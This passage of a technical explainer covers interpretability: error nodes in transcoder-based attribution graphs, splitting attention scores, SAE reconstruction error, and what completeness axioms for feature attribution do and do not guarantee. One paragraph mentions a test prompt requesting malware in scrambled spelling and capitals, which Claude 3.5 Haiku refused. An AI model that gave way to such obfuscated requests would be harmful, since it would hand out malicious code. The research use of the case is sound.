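| The 10 strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| The 360 strongest in all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The threshold version reconstructed the MLP outputs worst, but it had a higher replacement score than the version with 10 features per layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the threshold version's larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the errors.

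*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The models and prompts differ, so this doesn't show that its transcoders are better.

### Errors in attention scores

Attribution graphs with fixed attention weights show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend them by splitting the attention score, the number that softmax turns into an attention weight. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. With an SAE for the stream, the score is

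$$\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q\Big)^\top W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j a_j v_j + b + e_k\Big),$$

where $a_i v_i$ is the part from feature $i$, $b$ is the bias, $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the errors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Multiplying out gives a term for every pair of features, and also terms that pair a feature, the bias or an error with the bias or an error. Together they add up to the score.

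The error can account for a larger share of the score than of either stream. If the stream at each position were a single number, 10, with 9 from features and 1 from the error, the score would be 10 × 10 = 100. Pairs of features would contribute 81, and terms that involve an error would contribute 19.

The bias terms can be informative. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the query position's bias interacted with "correct answer" features at the key position. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attention heads involved tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and even more when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. But they couldn't trace how the model had identified the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other tokens.

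They used SAEs on the residual stream because two alternatives, which replace or rewrite each attention layer's output, accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes then dominated the attributions. The disadvantage is that effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear. Splitting the score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which depends on the other tokens' scores too.

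### How large and how predictable the error is

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalized error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base were the hardest to reconstruct. With 10 active features per layer, unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

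These last figures exclude tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the average size. Zhuo and colleagues discarded these tokens in both training and evaluation. Almost all of them were the first token of a text, where massive activations commonly occur.

The error is partly predictable rather than random noise. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation, and tested it on held-out activations. For the SAEs they compared by size and sparsity, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Predicting only the error's squared length was easier, with 70–95% of the variance explained. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

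The SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this can't fully explain the predicted error. If shortening were the only cause, the predicted error would be a small copy of the activation, and the cosine similarity between them would be 1 rather than about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues also review Gurnee's finding that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. The errors may therefore be harmful only because they point in directions the model uses.

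### Missing features or the wrong form

A large error node could mean that the transcoder hasn't learned some features yet, in which case more features or better training should shrink it. It could also mean that part of the model's computation isn't a sum of a few active features, in which case more training of the same kind won't remove it.

There is good evidence that some features are missing. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. Halving it would take about 75 times as many features, if the trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested.

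Unfamiliar text can also produce large errors. In a test by Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical ones, and training on more such text might help.

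The evidence for the second explanation comes mainly from the part of the error that Engels and colleagues' regression couldn't predict. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this part stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was about the same. A better method for choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. New SAEs trained separately on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part. The features learned from the unpredictable part were also slightly harder to interpret.

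These results suggest but don't prove that some error will remain however large the SAE is. The difference between 59% and 54% is small, and in some other layers the unpredictable part did shrink slightly with size. An SAE can also create unpredictable errors by activating the wrong features. Both explanations are probably partly right, and you can't tell which one applies on a given prompt from the size of the error node.

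Using the MLP's own neurons as components avoids reconstruction error entirely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a replacement score of 1.0 for graphs built from full MLPs. But these graphs have many more active components than transcoder graphs, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. With only 10 to 100 active components, one family of transcoders scored higher than MLPs restricted to some of their neurons, while another family didn't. Ameisen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for transcoders over neurons in their own models.

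## What completeness axioms require and what they do not guarantee

Contributions can add up exactly without being accurate, as in attribution graphs. Many researchers still treat adding up as an axiom, a property that every acceptable method must have. The axiom has several names, and its versions differ in the total that the contributions must equal.

| Name | Method | Requirement | Total | Leftover |
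| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Shapley values | $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ | Change from the empty set | $v(\emptyset)$ stays outside; game theorists set it to 0 |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(x)$ | Whole output | Listed as $\phi_0$ |
| Completeness | Integrated gradients | $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$ | Change from the baseline | $f(x')$ stays outside |
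| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | $\sum_i C_i = \Delta y$ | Change from the reference | The reference output stays outside |
| Conservation | LRP | $\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}$ | Whole output | The inputs must absorb it |
| FullGrad's completeness | Full gradient | $r(S(x), x) = f(x)$ for some function $r$ | Whole output | The biases have their own entries |

For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5$ at (4, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and DeepLIFT attributions must sum to 11, the change in output from the baseline. Conservation requires LRP attributions to sum to 16, the full output. These totals are equal only if the output at the baseline is zero, though Sarpong and Commey write that all three methods preserve the change from a baseline.

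Srinivas and Fleuret use the loosest version of completeness for FullGrad. It requires only that one fixed formula recover the output from the map $S(x)$ and the input, so the entries of the map don't have to sum to any particular value. For networks without biases, the plain gradient satisfies this. For example, the gradient of $2x_1 + 3x_2$ is (2, 3), which sums to 5, but multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the input (4, 1) and adding the products gives the output, 11.

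### How little the sum constrains

A rule can give the whole change in the output to the first feature that differs from its baseline value and still satisfy completeness. In the example, this rule gives 11 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Attributions of 0 and 11, or 1,000 and −989, are also complete, because each pair sums to 11.

This rule also satisfies three other common axioms:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this follows from completeness, since the feature has to receive the entire change.
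- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same contributions.
- Linearity: the contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their contributions.

But the rule can give the whole change to a feature that the model ignores. The dummy axiom, also called sensitivity(b), excludes this by requiring zero attribution for such features. The rule also treats interchangeable features differently, which the symmetry axiom forbids.

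### Which axioms single out one method

For a given value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, Shapley values are the only contributions that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The proof uses the fact that every such value function is a weighted sum of simple ones, each equal to 1 when all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. For each simple function, the dummy axiom gives zero to everything outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally among its members. Linearity then determines the contributions for the weighted sum.

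For $x_1 x_2 + 5$ at (2, 3) with a baseline of (1, 0), the value function after subtracting the baseline output of 5 is 3 times the simple function for $x_2$ alone plus 3 times the simple function for the pair. The two inputs split the pair's 3 equally, so $x_2$ gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and $x_1$ gets 1.5.

Lundberg and Lee derive Shapley values from a different set of axioms. They require local accuracy, and also that missing features get zero and that a feature's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. Their proof also assumes a value function. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* points out that one has to choose this function before applying Shapley values to a model.

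Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients by first citing a theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. A path method follows a path from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effects along the way. They then prove that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally.

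The restriction to a single path is necessary because averages over several paths satisfy the same axioms. Shapley values with a single reference average over all the paths that change one feature at a time. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

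None of these theorems helps to choose the baseline, and each baseline has its own unique answer.

Once the baseline is fixed, the axioms fully determine the attributions for models without interactions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and the dummy axiom assign the whole change in output to that feature and zero to the others. Linearity extends this to any sum of one-feature functions. Methods that satisfy all three axioms and use the same baseline can therefore differ only in how they attribute interactions.

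Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that any such method equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus the method's attribution of whatever the tangent line misses. For methods that are stable under small changes to the model, they bound the second part by a multiple of the number of features times the model's maximum curvature. The bound is informative for nearly linear models, but much less so for networks with thousands of inputs. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but the curvature at a corner grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, and so does the bound.

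### Complete maps cannot be locally constant

Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, each input feature has a constant effect on the output. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map of feature importance weakly dependent if it is also constant within each such region. They prove that a map with one number per feature cannot, in general, be both weakly dependent and complete, even under their loose definition of completeness.

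In a given region, a network with $D$ inputs computes $w \cdot x + b$, which has $D + 1$ parameters. A weakly dependent map turns these into $D$ numbers, so different parameters must sometimes produce the same map. With one input, for example, $2x + 3$ and $2x + 7$ both have a gradient of 2. No formula can therefore recover the output from the map and the input, because it would give the same result for two different linear functions everywhere in the region.

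(The counting step assumes that the map changes continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, one could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.)

The proof doesn't apply to networks without biases, or to a change in output between two points in the same linear region. In both cases there is no bias term to encode, so the map has to encode only the $D$ weights.

If the contributions must sum to the output, the conflict occurs even without biases. The function $3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 16 at (4, 4) and 8 at (2, 2), and the same two contributions cannot sum to both.

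To show how this affects integrated gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Their function is zero elsewhere, so it has jumps that a ReLU network can't produce. But the network $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - 1)$ matches it in both regions. With a baseline of (0, 0), both versions give these results:

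| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |

All three inputs are in the same linear region, where raising $x_1$ has three times the effect of raising $x_2$. Yet integrated gradients ranks $x_1$ first for one input, tied with $x_2$ for another, and second for the third. This happens because the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) adds 1 to the attribution of $x_1$ and 3 to that of $x_2$, and $x_1$ gains more than $x_2$ only after that point.

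Srinivas and Fleuret consider the last two rows counterintuitive. The rows are misleading about which input has more effect now, but they correctly describe how the output rose from 0, because the first part of the rise came mostly from $x_2$.

The full gradient avoids the conflict by adding entries for the biases. In the ReLU network, the gradient (3, 1) and the bias contributions of −2 and +2 are the same at all three inputs, and together with the input they recover the output.

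### What complete methods cannot tell about local behavior

Completeness also conflicts with local irrelevance. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes of at least $30,000 and 0 otherwise. A small change to an income of $60,000 doesn't affect the output, so one might want income to have a contribution of zero. With a baseline of zero income, however, completeness requires a contribution of 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a threshold function like this to prove that the two requirements are incompatible.

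In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this conflict. They ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the output would change as one feature varies near its current value. This matters for recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and for finding spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the model responds to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

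The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means only that, in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets what it would get for its own function alone. There are two further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline values lie outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behavior in question with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this.

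Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's inference as a statistical test between two kinds of local behavior, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity (unrelated to the axioms above) is the test's worst-case probability of detecting the second behavior when it is present. Specificity is its worst-case probability of not reporting it when the first is present. A coin flip that ignores the model gets 0.5 on both. The theorem is

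$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so no test based on these attributions has a better worst-case guarantee than random guessing.

One feature is enough to see why. With a baseline of 0, compare these three models at $x = 1$:

| Model | Attribution | Output at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 2/3)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
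| $2x - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1/2)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Any complete method must give these attributions, because the single feature has to receive the whole change in output from the baseline. The first two models have the same attribution but respond to $x$ in opposite directions. The third has an attribution of zero although its output is sensitive to $x$. The gradients, 1, −1 and −2, distinguish all three. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects local sensitivity if the changes are small enough, but that methods that are both complete and linear have no such guarantee even then.

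The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every trained network. It also doesn't show that attribution methods must disagree with one another, as Sarpong and Commey suggest.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baselines are 0.8 and −0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so the signs differ for about 31% of models.

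The printed statement is missing a condition on the average baseline, though. A single baseline of 0.775 meets the stated conditions, but the signs then differ for only about 2% of models. The bound holds if the baselines average zero, as in the example.

### The experiments and their limits

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five methods on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The local methods did much better on some tabular tasks. These were the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model near the input). On images, all five methods were close to guessing, so completeness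 can't be the only cause of the failures there.

The poor result on recourse may come partly from the test's assumption that a larger attribution is evidence that raising the feature raises the output. This assumption fails even for the model $2x$. At $x = -1$ with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives −2, although the slope is +2. Dividing the attribution by the difference from the baseline, −1, would recover the slope.

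The tabular features averaged zero, so many of their values were below a zero baseline. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value could be below it. This objection about the baseline doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every possible way of using the attributions, or the test for spurious features, which used only the size of the attributions.

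Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the risk with a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem for continuous features does not directly cover this case, because a criterion either applies or doesn't. But interactions can cause the same mistake, as in the admissions rule where gender decided the outcome and had a Shapley value of zero.

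They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark's pixels many times and look at the output. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect an output change of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

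*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead converts a trained network into one that bases its predictions on groups of features, and it learns the groups during training. According to the paper, learning the groups avoids a theoretical limit on the performance of networks that base their predictions on single features or fixed groups.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" describes the ranking there, so the theorem doesn't concern contributions that add up to an output. The paper's remedy is to average attributions over many models, which makes them more stable but leaves the ranking incomplete within groups of correlated features.

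A complete attribution also explains the model, not the quantity the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP for giving credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise and another measures only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the readings are 5 and 2, the contributions with a zero baseline are 5 and −2, which sum to the model's output of 3. The second sensor is unrelated to the signal, but the model uses it, so −2 is wrong only if it is read as a claim about the signal.

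### Building attributions without completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They add a continuity condition, which requires that the attributions converge whenever a sequence of models converges to another model. Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose attributions for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box-shaped region of the input space and 0 outside it.
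2. Approximate the network with a weighted sum of many small boxes, and use linearity to add up their attributions.
3. Shrink the boxes. The sum becomes an integral of the network's output, weighted according to the choice in the first step.

In the two-feature example, the contribution of $x_1$ is the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ varies uniformly from 0 to 1. For $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5$ at (1, 0), this gives 8.5 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. They sum to 14.5, although the output is 7, because both contributions include the full bias of 5. A third feature with no effect on the output would get 7.5, the average output.

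Subtracting this average from each contribution gives 1, −1.5 and 0, which sum to −0.5, the output minus the average output. The framework permits this subtraction because the weights can be negative. It can therefore also produce contributions that add up to this difference, at least for models without interactions, but it doesn't require them to. The user chooses the weights instead of a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how to pick weights that do well on a given evaluation measure for linear models, but this requires knowing in advance which features are important.

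### Why the sum is still useful

Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness modestly, as a check that an attribution is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". The check is good at revealing missing terms. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from 0 and is almost flat at $x = 1$. There, gradient times input gives $x$ a contribution of only 0.034, although the output has risen by 0.993. Comparing the contribution with this total shows that the small value is not evidence that $x$ hardly matters. The same check can reveal a forgotten bias or normalization layer in a transformer.

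Completeness also fixes the units of the contributions, so checking their sum can show that they are all twice as large as they should be, which a test of their ranking can't. The scale matters when someone uses the contributions as amounts, such as parts of an insurance premium, but it matters less for rankings. When Grabska-Barwińska retrained networks without biases, complete contributions did not improve the best visual explanations.

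Checking completeness is informative only if the sum could have been wrong. Sarpong and Commey note that completeness is a trivial test for methods that satisfy it by definition. It is also a trivial test for KernelSHAP and attribution graphs, whose sums are correct no matter how poor the individual contributions are.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

Since the axioms don't determine the baseline or the value function, Sarpong and Commey propose that every study that uses attributions report these choices. Their checklist has ten items, which they illustrate with integrated gradients on an image classifier:

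| Item | Their example |
| --- | --- |
| Model and output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| Features and display | Individual pixels |
| Baseline | Blurred copy of the image |
| Value function | Single reference |
| Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and others |
| Approximation error | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
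| Sanity check | Passed a test that randomizes the network's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | A score for each |
| Known failure modes | Flat regions, unnatural images along the path |

The second item also covers steps applied after a method has computed complete contributions. Taking absolute values or rescaling, for example, can change the contributions so that they no longer add up to the required total.

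The checklist doesn't require the size of the leftover. In the example, a reader learns that the baseline is a blurred image but not what logit the network gives it. If the logit is 18 for the photograph and 2 for the blurred copy, the contributions explain most of the output, but if the blurred copy's logit is 15, they explain only a small part. Sarpong and Commey also name the conservation rule among the choices that researchers should state, but none of the ten items explicitly requires it.

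They exclude research on the internal workings of networks because it doesn't produce a list of contributions from the input features. Logit attribution does produce a list of contributions, though from heads and layers, and these depend on choices that the checklist doesn't mention, such as whether the normalization scale is frozen and which component includes each bias.
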